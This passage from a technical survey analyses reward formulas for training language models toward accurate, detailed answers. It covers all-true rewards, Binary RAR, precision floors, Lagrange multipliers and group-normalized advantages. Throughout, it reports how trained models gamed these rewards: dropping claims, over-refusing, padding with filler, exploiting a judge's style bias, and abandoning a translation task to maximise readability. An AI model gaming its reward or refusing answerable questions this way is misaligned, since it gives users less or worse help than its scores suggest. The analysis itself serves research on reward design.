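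Choosing the width w means balancing a useful signal for inaccurate models against withholding credit from inaccurate answers. With w at 0.05, g is only 0.0003 at a precision of 0.4 and 0.002 at 0.5, so a very inaccurate model gets hardly more signal than under a hard floor. With w at 0.2, g is 0.12 and 0.18 at the same precisions, but an answer with a precision of 0.6 keeps 27% of its credit for detail.

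### The arithmetic of an all-true reward

If the claims in an answer are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 60% for ten claims, 36% for twenty and 21% for thirty. Adding any claim that is less than certain lowers the expected reward, so the inclusion threshold is a probability of 1. An answer with no claims always passes unless the designer adds a rule against it.

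A designer can pay S for passing instead of 1. An answer with T claims, each with probability p, then earns T × p^T on average, and a further claim pays if

p > T/(T + 1)

Under an all-true reward, a claim is worth adding only if its probability of being true exceeds a threshold that rises with length, from 0.50 for the second claim to 0.91 for the eleventh and 0.97 for the thirty-first. Under a sum of precision and the plain count, the threshold falls as the answer grows. If every claim has the same probability p of being true, the best length under the all-true reward is about −1/ln p, which gives 19 or 20 claims at a p of 0.95 and 4 or 5 at 0.8. Even at the best length, the answer contains a false claim more often than not. In the pool, the model would state the ten claims that have a 0.95 probability of being true and stop.

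Unlike expected precision, the expected all-true reward depends on whether errors are independent. If ten claims are each 95% likely to be true, the answer passes about 60% of the time when the claims are independent, but 95% of the time when they are always true or false together. Adding a claim lowers the chance of passing only if the claim could be false while all the others are true, so a claim that can be wrong only if an earlier one is wrong doesn't lower it. Errors after the first also carry no extra penalty, so an answer with one false claim scores the same as an answer with thirty.

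### Verifier errors

An all-true reward magnifies the verifier's mistakes. Suppose an answer has 30 true claims and the verifier wrongly rejects each one independently with 2% probability. The answer passes only 55% of the time, though its expected precision score is still 0.98. At a 5% error rate, it passes 21% of the time. A ten-claim answer would pass 82% of the time at the lower error rate and 60% at the higher one, so wrongful rejections work like a penalty on length.

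With a floor at 0.8, the same 30 claims pass 97% of the time if the verifier rejects 10% of true claims, but only 35% of the time if it rejects 25%. Rates near 25% are plausible on obscure subjects, since the human audit by Amatya and colleagues found that many of a verifier's rejections were wrong.

Counting only contradicted claims as errors avoids most wrongful rejections, but it lets through false claims that the evidence doesn't cover. An answer with ten independent claims, each 75% likely to be true, passes 46% of the time if the evidence contradicts 30% of false claims, compared with 6% if it contradicts all of them.

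### Binary RAR

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, uses this rule in its binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). The researchers collect up to ten web pages for each training question in advance. A verifier compares the whole answer with the eight most relevant passages and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Because the verifier doesn't extract claims first, training is two to four times faster than with VERISCORE.

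The paper argues that a binary reward is harder to game, because a continuous score gives partial credit for changes in style that don't make an answer more accurate. The arithmetic supports part of this argument. Filler raises plain precision by diluting errors, but it cannot raise an all-true reward, whether or not the answer contains an error. However, a model can still game a binary reward by deleting doubtful claims, which raises the expected reward.

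The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The figures for incorrect claims are averages over two sets of long answers, and the other two columns give scores on general tests of answer quality.

| Training | Incorrect claims | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| Continuous VERISCORE reward | 40.6% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

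Binary RAR and the continuous reward reduced errors by similar amounts on this model, but only the continuous reward lowered the quality scores much. The gap in errors was wider on Qwen3-4B, with 37.7% for Binary RAR and 46.9% for the continuous reward.

On biographies, Binary RAR cut claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Removing 16.4 claims at random would have removed about 4.8 correct ones, so the model seems to have been very good at dropping incorrect claims.

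A reward with an inclusion threshold of 1 should have pushed the model much further toward silence. It didn't, probably because of the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the original model. In the researchers' comparison, a KL coefficient of 0.001 produced overly short, uninformative answers and lower AlpacaEval scores, while 0.003 prevented this. The main run on Qwen3-8B used 0.001, so the safe value probably depends on the model. The researchers planned to stop any run that lost more than 10% on a general test, but the continuous run in the table lost 23% on AlpacaEval.

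On short questions, "I don't know" earns the same reward as a correct answer, so a model that always declined would earn the maximum reward. After training, however, Qwen3-8B declined only 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the instructions required an answer, its accuracy was 20.6%, about the same as the 20.2% before training, so it had evidently learned when to decline without losing knowledge.

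Three variants help show which part of the reward design matters. The first gave 1 to answers with a VERISCORE precision of at least 0.5 and 0 to the rest, a hard floor without a detail term. It still lowered answer quality, so making a reward binary isn't enough to preserve quality. The second scored the share of claims that no passage contradicted, and the model responded with true but less relevant statements. The third used the verifier's rating from 0 to 10, and the model exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. The researchers conclude that the reward has to be binary and based on the whole answer. They did not test a version that requires evidence for every claim.

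### A second comparison with a continuous reward

Luo and colleagues trained five models with each of the two rewards, as baselines for their own method. Their continuous reward included the logarithm of the count and a relevance term. The scores are F1, averaged over five question sets.

| Model | Before training | Continuous reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
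| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards' F1 scores never differed by more than 0.7 points. Similar F1 scores could result from opposite changes in precision and recall, but precision and recall were also close. The largest gap in average precision was on Qwen3-8B, where Binary RAR reached 62.7 and the continuous reward 60.3. Nearly all of that gap came from a single set of questions.

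Neither reward improved precision by more than about 2.5 points on any model, which is hard to reconcile with the large reductions reported in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. The two papers used different evaluators and mostly different questions, and researchers may tune a baseline less carefully than their own method. The result still suggests that the advantage of a binary reward is not robust, and that adding a relevance term may remove much of the continuous reward's weakness.

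Luo and colleagues put a precision floor on each step of the model's reasoning instead of on the whole answer. In the training examples, a step counts as reliable if the share of its claims that are supported reaches a threshold, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer to rely only on such steps. Training on these examples raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 60.2 to 70.8 but lowered its recall from 79.4 to 73.1. Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best F1. For single claims, the best cut-off would be half the F1 score, which is slightly lower, so the choice of threshold partly reflects the fact that F1 can favor including doubtful claims.

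### An all-true reward with a density penalty

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter rule, under which every claim needs support from reference material. Their reward for long answers is

all-true score − 0.2 × format penalty − 0.2 × density penalty

A judge sets the density penalty at 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for one with some extra information and 1 for one that only just answers the question. A fully supported answer therefore scores 1.0 if it is rich and 0.8 if it is bare. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, going from five claims to ten lowers the chance that all of them are supported from 77% to 60%. The extra 0.2 for richness roughly offsets the added risk from those five claims. The researchers also removed the KL penalty, which left little else to keep answers long.

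The trained models were Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The last column is the product of the two before it. Of the three sets, only Facts Grounding supplies a document to answer from.

| Model and test | Fully supported answers | Supported share of claims | Claims per answer | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, Facts Grounding | 35.0% → 79.4% | 85.2% → 94.0% | 14.2 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 5.1 |
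| MiMo, FActScore | 1.0% → 10.0% | 19.1% → 27.2% | 19.7 → 11.3 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo, LongFact | 32.0% → 51.5% | 84.7% → 91.2% | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| Qwen, Facts Grounding | 47.1% → 79.4% | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen, FActScore | 5.0% → 44.2% | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen, LongFact | 38.0% → 73.0% | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

The number of claims fell by between 32% and 62% across the three sets. The loss of supported claims depended on how accurate the model already was. On the FActScore biographies, most of the original claims were wrong, so the cuts mainly removed errors, as with Binary RAR. On the other two sets, more than four fifths of the claims were already supported, and the answers lost between a quarter and three fifths of their supported claims.

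Errors also clustered in some answers. If the untrained Qwen model's errors on Facts Grounding had been independent, only about 22% of answers would have had every claim supported, at 8.5 claims per answer. The measured share was 47%. An all-true reward therefore penalizes long answers somewhat less than a calculation that assumes independent errors would suggest.

Some of the improvement came from refusals. Human checkers found that the trained Qwen model refused about 30% of the FActScore questions, and MiMo about 20%. The evaluation counts an answer without claims as fully supported, so refusals could account for most of Qwen's 44.2%. (MiMo's refusal rate is higher than its score in the table, so it presumably comes from another version of the model, which scored 21.2%.)

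Wang and colleagues trace this caution to the short questions in the same training, where a correct answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. MiMo learned to refuse quickly. Its rate of wrong answers on TriviaQA, a quiz set, fell sharply in the first 40 steps, while most of its gain in accuracy came later. But refusing could depend on the prompt's wording. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left this instruction out of all the test prompts, the model no longer recognised any unanswerable questions.

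Because answers became so short, the researchers tried two replacements for the density penalty:

- A judge compared the answer with one from the original model and gave credit if the new answer was more informative, ignoring accuracy. The number of claims hardly rose. The researchers suspect that the judge preferred the shorter answers anyway because the original ones contained so many errors.
- The reward included the number of claims divided by the number in the original model's answer, up to a maximum of 1. Answers became longer, but accuracy was the lowest of the three versions on every test set.

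The second result is unsurprising because the ratio counts false claims as well as true ones. Once an answer has failed the all-true test, adding guesses can only raise its reward, until it has as many claims as the original.

Replacing the all-true score with plain precision made claims slightly more accurate but gave no clear advantage in fully supported answers, according to a comparison the researchers put in an appendix. Like the results of Luo and colleagues, this suggests that binary scoring matters less than *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* found. The choice of judge may matter more, since the stricter GPT-OSS-120B gave better results than Gemini Flash in preliminary runs. A strict judge is probably safer when it has the reference text than when it must search for evidence.

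In safety training, *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) found a clearer advantage for graded scores. A judge's estimated probability that an answer is safe worked better as a reward than the same estimate rounded to 0 or 1. However, all 15 saved versions of the Llama model trained with the graded reward lost to the original on AlpacaEval. Adding a helpfulness term for harmless prompts prevented most of this decline.

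### Adding coverage to an all-true score

In their 2026 follow-up, Wang and colleagues replaced the density penalty with coverage of a checklist, in the sum

0.5 × all-true score + 0.5 × coverage

On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the all-true reward alone raised the share of fully supported answers from 20.6% to 51.2%, but coverage fell from 0.364 to 0.163. The sum reached almost the same share, 49.9%, with a coverage of 0.457 and twice as many factual sentences. On Qwen3-4B, the gap in fully supported answers was larger, with 25.8% for the sum and 41.2% for the all-true reward alone.

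With the sum, the threshold for including a claim also depends on how likely the rest of the answer is to be entirely true. Suppose a checklist has ten required points, each adding 0.04 to the reward, and only true claims count toward coverage. If the rest of the answer has a 50% chance of being entirely true, adding a claim that covers a new point raises the expected reward when the claim's probability of being true is above 0.86. If the chance is only 5%, the threshold falls to 0.38. The threshold is therefore lower on hard questions, where an all-true answer is unlikely and the model can increase its reward mainly through coverage.

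The all-true reward also harmed performance on other tasks. On CL-bench, which scores answers against task-specific checklists, DeepSeek's result fell from 0.064 to 0.017 with the all-true reward alone and rose to 0.075 with the sum. Wang and colleagues conclude that rewards should not require every claim to be supported before giving credit for coverage. They write that multiplying coverage by the all-true score did as badly on such tasks as the all-true reward alone, but their results tables include no run with the product. They also didn't test a precision floor below 1 with credit for detail once an answer meets it, which would allow a few errors without letting detail make up for many.

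## Constraints, trade-off curves and the choice of weights

A designer can set a floor for a model's average precision, rather than for each answer, and train the model to give as much detail as it can while staying above that floor. This can lead to a different result from maximizing a weighted sum, because some compromises between precision and detail don't maximize the sum for any choice of weights.

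### A compromise that no weight selects

Suppose a designer can choose among three trained models, with these average scores:

| Model | Precision | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Detailed | 0.60 | 0.90 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A model is Pareto optimal if no available model dominates it, and the Pareto-optimal models form the Pareto front. All three models here are on the front, so choosing among them is a matter of preference.

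A weighted sum never ranks the middle model first. If precision has weight w and detail has weight 1 − w, the middle model beats the brief one only when w is below 0.60 and beats the detailed one only when w is above about 0.73, so no weight satisfies both conditions. The detailed model scores highest when w is below 2/3, and the brief one when w is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3 they tie at 0.70, while the middle model scores 0.67. The designer can select the middle model with a floor, by requiring a precision of at least 0.7 and then taking the most detailed model that qualifies.

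On a graph of precision against detail, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximizing the sum means sliding this line outward until it touches the last available point. The middle model lies behind the line that joins the other two, so the sliding line always reaches one of them last. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explain geometrically why varying the weights reaches every part of the front only if the front is convex, which for quantities to be maximized means that it bulges outward.

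A nonlinear formula can favor a model that lies in a dent in the trade-off curve. Cubing precision and multiplying it by detail gives the middle model the highest score, 0.21, compared with 0.17 for the brief model and 0.19 for the detailed one. According to Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, the choice of formula affects, among other things, whether such regions can be reached.

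### Answering at random

Frommann's problem is to pick a single engineering design, but a language model can answer differently each time. If a service randomly sends 57% of questions to the brief model and 43% to the detailed one, average detail is 0.50 and average precision is 0.80, above the middle model's 0.75. With random choice allowed, the middle model is no longer Pareto optimal. A floor of 0.7 on average precision no longer selects it either, because sending 29% of questions to the brief model and 71% to the detailed one meets the floor with an average detail of 0.70.

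However, no reader receives an answer with a precision of 0.80. Each gets either a very short answer or one in which 40% of the claims are unsupported. Suppose the detail score is the number of supported claims divided by 20, and that every answer matches its model's average. The claims per answer are then:

| Source of answers | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share of all claims |
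|---|---|---|---|
| Brief model | 4 | 0.2 | 95% |
| Middle model | 10 | 3.3 | 75% |
| Detailed model | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 57/43 mixture | 10 | 5.3 | 66% |

The mixture produces as many supported claims as the middle model but about 60% more unsupported ones. Its average precision is higher only because the average gives a four-claim answer the same weight as a 30-claim answer.

The middle model is not in a dent in the trade-off curve when measured by these counts. It would score highest under a reward of one point per supported claim, minus a penalty of between about 0.9 and 1.9 points per unsupported claim. So a weighted sum may fail to favor a compromise because of the quantities it adds up, and a designer can sometimes fix this by counting unsupported claims instead of averaging precision.

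The dents may also be small in practice. In the pool of 40 candidate claims, with a target of 20 supported claims, an answer with the 15 most likely claims has an expected precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.66. Choosing at random between the 10-claim and 20-claim answers gives the same recall with a precision of 0.90. The checklist runs by Li and colleagues show a similar dent at the run with two thirds of the weight on truthfulness. A random mixture of the runs on either side would have had the same recall and about one point more precision, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

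### Scoring each answer or scoring the average

When the formula is precision cubed times detail, the mixture can score higher or lower than the middle model, depending on whether the designer applies the formula before or after averaging. If the designer applies it to each answer and then averages the results, the mixture scores 0.18 and the middle model scores 0.21. If the designer averages precision and detail first, the mixture scores 0.26 and the middle model still scores 0.21. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the first kind of score the expected scalarized return and the second the scalarized expected return.

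For a weighted sum, both calculations give the same result. For any formula applied to each answer, a mixture's score is the weighted average of its parts' scores, so it can't exceed the highest of those scores. Group-relative training scores each answer, so a model gets no extra reward for alternating between very short and very long answers.

Per-answer scoring seems right for someone who reads a single answer about a drug dose, since accurate answers to other people's questions don't help that reader. Scoring the average across answers makes more sense for an organization that collects thousands of them and checks every claim before using it, although that organization would probably care more about total errors than average precision.

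### Training with a multiplier

To enforce a floor on average precision, designers commonly use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts as it goes. If D is the detail score, τ the floor and μ the multiplier, the model maximizes the average of

D + μ(P − τ)

and training repeats these steps:

1. The model writes answers to a batch of questions, and a program measures the precision and detail of each.
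2. Training updates the model with D + μP as the reward. The floor τ drops out because it is the same for every answer.
3. The program compares the batch's average precision with τ. It raises μ if the average is too low and lowers it if the average is above the floor, but never below zero.

The change in μ is usually a step size times the shortfall. With a floor of 0.80 and a step size of 0.5, a batch with an average precision of 0.70 raises μ from 1.00 to 1.05, and a batch at 0.86 lowers it by 0.03.

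At any moment, the reward is an ordinary weighted sum. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) writes it with fixed weights for the aims to maximize and multipliers for the constraints. According to *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which uses the method with group-relative training to produce database queries, each floor corresponds to a particular best multiplier. A floor of 90% precision is easier for the designer to interpret than a weight of 0.1 on the logarithm of a claim count.

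Because the reward is still a weighted sum, the method can't settle on a model in a dent. Suppose the three models above are the only options and the floor is 0.7. With μ at zero, the detailed model scores highest, but its precision is only 0.60, so μ rises. Once μ passes 2, the brief model scores highest, and its precision of 0.95 makes μ fall. Training would alternate between the two and never choose the middle model, even though that model satisfies the floor.

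Averaged over time, such a run would approach the 29/71 mixture, but it could end with either model. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the usual method guarantees only that the averages of the models and multipliers over the run converge, not that the final model does. They also note that the best solution to a constrained problem may have to be random. Real models change gradually and may pass through intermediate behaviour, so a practical safeguard is to save several versions during training and test each against the floor.

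Multipliers can also react too slowly. Moskovitz and colleagues found that momentum, a common way to smooth updates, could keep a multiplier high long after the model had met the constraint. They used a smooth curve to limit the multipliers to a fixed range. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method, found that the curve itself slowed the multipliers down, and replaced it with a simple cut-off.

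A worse problem arises if no model can reach the floor. If the verifier accepts only 80% of true claims, for example, even perfectly accurate answers have an average measured precision of about 0.80, so a floor of 0.85 is impossible to meet. The multiplier then keeps rising until the detail term hardly matters and the model is effectively trained on precision alone, which pushes it toward vague answers. Capping the multiplier reduces this risk, but training then no longer enforces the floor.

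### From safety to factuality

The method reached language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They wanted to maximize helpfulness while keeping every response below a harm limit, but they considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They limited average harm instead and added an adjustable margin to make harmful responses rarer.

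They applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. On their test prompts, people judged 53.1% of the original model's responses harmful and 2.5% of the final model's. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose. An average limit falls short of the original aim because it can still allow some harmful responses, such as the remaining 2.5%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on the probability that a trained model satisfies even the average limit.

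Dai and colleagues compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. The multiplier method also uses a weighted sum at every step, so this result is a little surprising. A fixed weight between those they tried might have done as well, or changing the weight during training might help the model reach a better result, as Moskovitz and colleagues suspect.

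In their own experiments, they trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using one score for word overlap with a reference reply and another for matching the reply's intent. Raising either score improved results on an independent evaluation up to a point, then worsened them. They set these turning points as targets and trained the model to reach them while staying as close as possible to its original version. Two versions of this method beat fixed weights, although the evaluation used only automatic measures. Moving the targets up or down by 10% gave worse results.

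This suggests a ceiling on detail as well as a floor on precision, since extra claims may stop helping readers long before they stop raising the claim count. But Moskovitz and colleagues needed ten training runs to find the turning points to use as targets, as many as they used to tune the fixed weights, so the constraint saved no tuning in that experiment. They later got strong results from a single run, twice as long, that adjusted the targets during training. A precision floor may need less searching, because a designer can often say in advance how many errors are acceptable.

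More recent work applies multipliers to problems closer to factuality:

- *HIPO* (2026) keeps a model's average compliance with the operator's instructions above a floor while making its answers as useful as possible to the user.
- *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains a detector of false statements, with limits on how much its verdict can change when the wording does.
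- *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shortens a model's reasoning while keeping its average accuracy close to that of a reference model.

None of these trains a model to write long factual answers, so any conclusion about precision and detail is indirect. The last is the closest, though it reduces length, whereas a factuality reward would increase detail. Its relative floor could be useful for factual answers, because a model could stay within two points of the original model's precision on the same questions even on subjects where 90% precision isn't achievable.

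### What an average floor allows

A floor on average precision lets accurate answers on some subjects make up for inaccurate ones on others. Suppose half the questions are about familiar subjects and half are about obscure ones. A model with a precision of 0.95 on the first half and 0.65 on the second averages 0.80, so it passes a floor of 0.80. If the same floor applied to each answer, the model would typically get no credit for answers about obscure subjects until it cut its doubtful claims.

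The multiplier doesn't correct this imbalance, because it is the same for every question. Suppose μ is 2, the detail score is recall with a target of 20, and an answer already has 19 claims. Adding another claim raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 63% chance of being true on the familiar subjects, or 43% on the obscure ones. The model can therefore raise its reward by guessing on obscure subjects, while its accuracy on familiar ones keeps the average above the floor.

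A designer can reduce this by giving each group of subjects its own floor and multiplier. Each batch then needs enough questions from every group to measure that group's precision reliably. A floor that suits familiar subjects could also be unreachable for obscure ones.

An average floor gives a weak model more to learn from than a hard floor on each answer, because the reward still differs between an answer with a precision of 0.60 and one with 0.40. An average floor might therefore suit early training, with a per-answer floor added once most answers can pass it.

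### Finding a point on the curve

Designers who don't want to fix a floor in advance can map the available trade-offs and then choose. The most direct way is a weight sweep, which trains a separate model for each of several weights. Each weight needs a full training run, and many of the runs can be redundant. In the pool of 40 claims, suppose a designer gives precision a weight of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with the rest on recall and a target of 20. The best answer has 26 claims for the seven lowest weights, 20 claims for a weight of 0.7, and 10 for the rest. (At weights of 0 and 1, other lengths score equally well.) The eleven runs would produce only three kinds of answer, with nearly all the change between 0.6 and 0.8.

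Interpolation, sometimes called a rewarded soup, needs only two training runs. The designer trains one copy of a model for precision and another for detail, then averages their parameters, the numbers that determine each model's behaviour. Making a blend, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, takes almost no computation, and running it takes no more than running either original. Unlike a random choice between the two models, a blend is a single model that could give moderately detailed answers every time, though this isn't guaranteed. Averaging parameters doesn't average behaviour, so a blend can turn out better or worse than the straight line between the two models. Blending tends to work best if both copies started from the same model and haven't changed too much. The designer still has to test each blend, which takes many verifier calls.

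One model can also learn the whole range of trade-offs. During training, the program picks a weight or a required confidence level for each question, states it in the prompt, and scores every answer to that question accordingly. If the reward gives points per claim, the stated confidence level would set the penalty for an unsupported claim. After training, readers can choose their own level, which answers the objection that engineers shouldn't choose it for them.

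This takes one training run, but probably a longer one, because the model has to learn to behave differently at each setting. The model may also learn to ignore the stated level, so designers have to check that precision changes when the requested level does. *Factuality on Demand* found that prompting an ordinary model isn't a reliable substitute.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents LARA, a method that applies the trade-off between reward and harm while the model generates its answer, without retraining the model. A similar approach to factuality would make the balance between precision and informativeness easy to change later, but it could only draw on what the original model already tends to write.

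### Comparing formulas by their curves

Each training run gives one point on a formula's trade-off curve, so comparing two runs often can't show which formula is better. Suppose a product gives a precision of 0.80 and a detail score of 0.50, while a sum gives 0.72 and 0.60, so neither is better on both measures. With more weight on precision, the sum might reach 0.80 and 0.55, which would beat the product, or 0.80 and 0.45, which would be worse. Even if the product had scored higher on both measures, the reason might have been a poor choice of weight for the sum.

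Maura-Rivero and colleagues searched over several settings for their transformed reward, then compared the best one with a single sum that weighted helpfulness and harmlessness equally. A sum with more weight on harmlessness might have achieved part of the same gain. Ryu and colleagues' test of the plain average has the same limitation. Dai and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing seven fixed weights, as did Moskovitz and colleagues by using equal tuning budgets.

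The amount of training also affects where a model lands on the trade-off curve. Amatya and colleagues' short training run with the Meta reward raised precision by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general factual requests, roughly a tenth of the published gains. Someone comparing that run with a fully trained model could mistake the effect of less training for the effect of a different reward formula.

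A trade-off curve can also leave out a quality that matters. The run by Chen and colleagues with precision and a small detail term would look excellent on a graph of precision and supported claims, but the filler in its responses would show up only if the graph had a third axis for relevance.

A convincing comparison would train models with each formula at several weights, using the same starting model and budget, and then measure which formula gives more detail at equal precision. At Verma's estimate of 16 runs per setting, comparing two formulas at six weights each would take 192 runs. Smaller comparisons can still be informative when one formula's curve lies far above the other's, but in most published tests the formulas differ by only a few points.

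## How comparison within a group changes the weights

In group-relative training, a reward term's influence on the model may not match its assigned weight. An answer's advantage depends only on how its reward differs from those of the other answers to the same question, so a term that hardly varies within a group has little influence, however large its weight.

### Weight times spread

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, and the reward for each is its precision, plus 0.1 if a judge prefers it to a reference answer. This reward is much like the one in Chen and colleagues' main run.

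| Answer | Precision | Win term | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.065 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.82 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.055 |
| D | 0.73 | 0.1 | 0.83 | +0.065 |

The wins determine which answers are above average, even though the reward formula gives precision ten times the weight of a win. This is because the precision scores have a standard deviation of only 0.011, compared with 0.05 for the win term. If the judge had preferred A and C, their advantages would be +0.035 and +0.045, and training would make them more likely even though they are the two least precise answers.

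*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the reward terms are uncorrelated and the group is large, each term's correlation with the advantage equals its spread divided by the spread of the total reward. For the spreads above, the correlations are 0.22 for precision and 0.98 for the win.

The balance between precision and the win term shifts from question to question. With precisions of 0.50, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80, the spread (standard deviation) would be 0.11, and precision would have more influence than the win. The balance also shifts during training. Once the model wins nearly every comparison, the win term is the same for all answers and no longer affects their relative scores. The same happens to capped recall when every answer reaches the target count.

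Ichihara and colleagues found a severe case of this problem when they trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. Their reward added an accuracy score to a readability score, and the readability score tended to vary more. Llama-3.2-3B eventually stopped writing Japanese and returned simplified English, which scored 0.99 for readability in one example. The model's average readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60.

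### Dividing by the standard deviation

In the example, the totals have a standard deviation of 0.060. The original version of GRPO divides by this number, which changes the advantages to −1.08, +0.91, −0.91 and +1.08. The division scales both terms by the same factor, so precision gains no influence relative to the win. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adds that a term with large values can largely determine the divisor. In its worked example, one reward supplies about 91% of the variance of the total. If a designer added precision, with a spread of 0.05, to the raw count of supported claims, with a spread of 10, the division would shrink precision differences to about 0.005.

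The division does change how much each question counts relative to the others. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning routes for vehicles, describes it as a hidden weight of one over the group's standard deviation. A group whose precision runs from 0.70 to 0.73, perhaps because of a single verifier error, produces advantages as large as a group whose precision runs from 0.40 to 1. In their DARLING experiments, Li and colleagues found that omitting the division helped when rewards were noisy.

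When the reward is a product, dividing by the group's standard deviation also helps by enlarging the small differences between products near zero. In a group of two, answers that score 0.010 and 0.017 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as answers that score 0.30 and 0.60. Answers with equal products still get equal advantages.

Suppose a reward with a hard precision floor gives each answer that reaches the floor its number of supported claims, S, and gives all other answers zero. If only one of eight answers reaches the floor, its advantage after division by the group's standard deviation is 2.65 whether S is 1 or 20, because the standard deviation is proportional to S. In groups where only one answer passes, rewarding S therefore no longer protects against single-claim answers.

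### Omitting the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which omits the division by the standard deviation. It also omits the division by each answer's length. That division made the penalty per word smaller in long bad answers than in short ones. In the paper's mathematics runs, these changes kept answers from growing wildly and made incorrect ones much shorter. Omitting the division by length could also matter for factuality, since it removes an incentive to bury errors in long answers.

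Without the division by the standard deviation, a passing answer with 20 supported claims gets four times the advantage of one with five, when each is the only answer in its group to pass. But products near zero again give a very weak signal. For an all-true reward, the change mainly affects questions on which few answers pass. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the size of GRPO's update on a pass-or-fail reward is proportional to the group's standard deviation, or to its square if the division is removed. Other things being equal, a drop from four passing answers in eight to one therefore shrinks the update to about 66% of its size with the division and 44% without it.

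Omitting the division does not rebalance the rewards in a sum. Ichihara and colleagues tested training with and without it on a simulated choice among 50 options, with three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Both versions learned slowly or failed to learn from the two less variable rewards.

### Normalizing each term separately

A more direct remedy is to put the terms on a common scale before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, do this in three steps:

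1. For each term, subtract the group's average and divide by that term's own standard deviation.
2. Multiply the results by the chosen weights and add them.
3. Rescale the sums across the whole batch of questions, which keeps the updates at a stable size.

*MO-GRPO* uses the same idea without the batch step. In the version of the example where the judge prefers A and C, neither term now dominates when the weights are equal. Before the last step, D, the most precise answer, has an advantage of +0.34, and A has an advantage of −0.34.

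Under GDPO, the designer has to apply the weights after normalization. If the 0.1 is part of the win term itself, dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, so a win worth 0.1 has the same effect as a win worth 10. If the designer instead multiplies the normalized win term by 0.1, precision has ten times as much influence as the win term. A weight tuned for an ordinary sum can therefore have a very different effect under GDPO.

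Separate normalization also changes which claims are worth stating. When the reward was precision plus λ times the logarithm of the supported count, the inclusion threshold was about P²/(P + λ), where P is precision. Weighting the two normalized terms equally sets λ to the spread of precision divided by the spread of the logarithm. The thresholds below assume a precision of 0.7 and fixed spreads.

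| Spread of precision | Spread of the logarithm | Effective λ | Inclusion threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

With the same written weights, adding a claim that is 40% likely to be true would lower the reward on some questions and raise it on others. The reward penalizes guesses least on questions where the answers contain similar numbers of supported claims, which seems an arbitrary reason to penalize them less.

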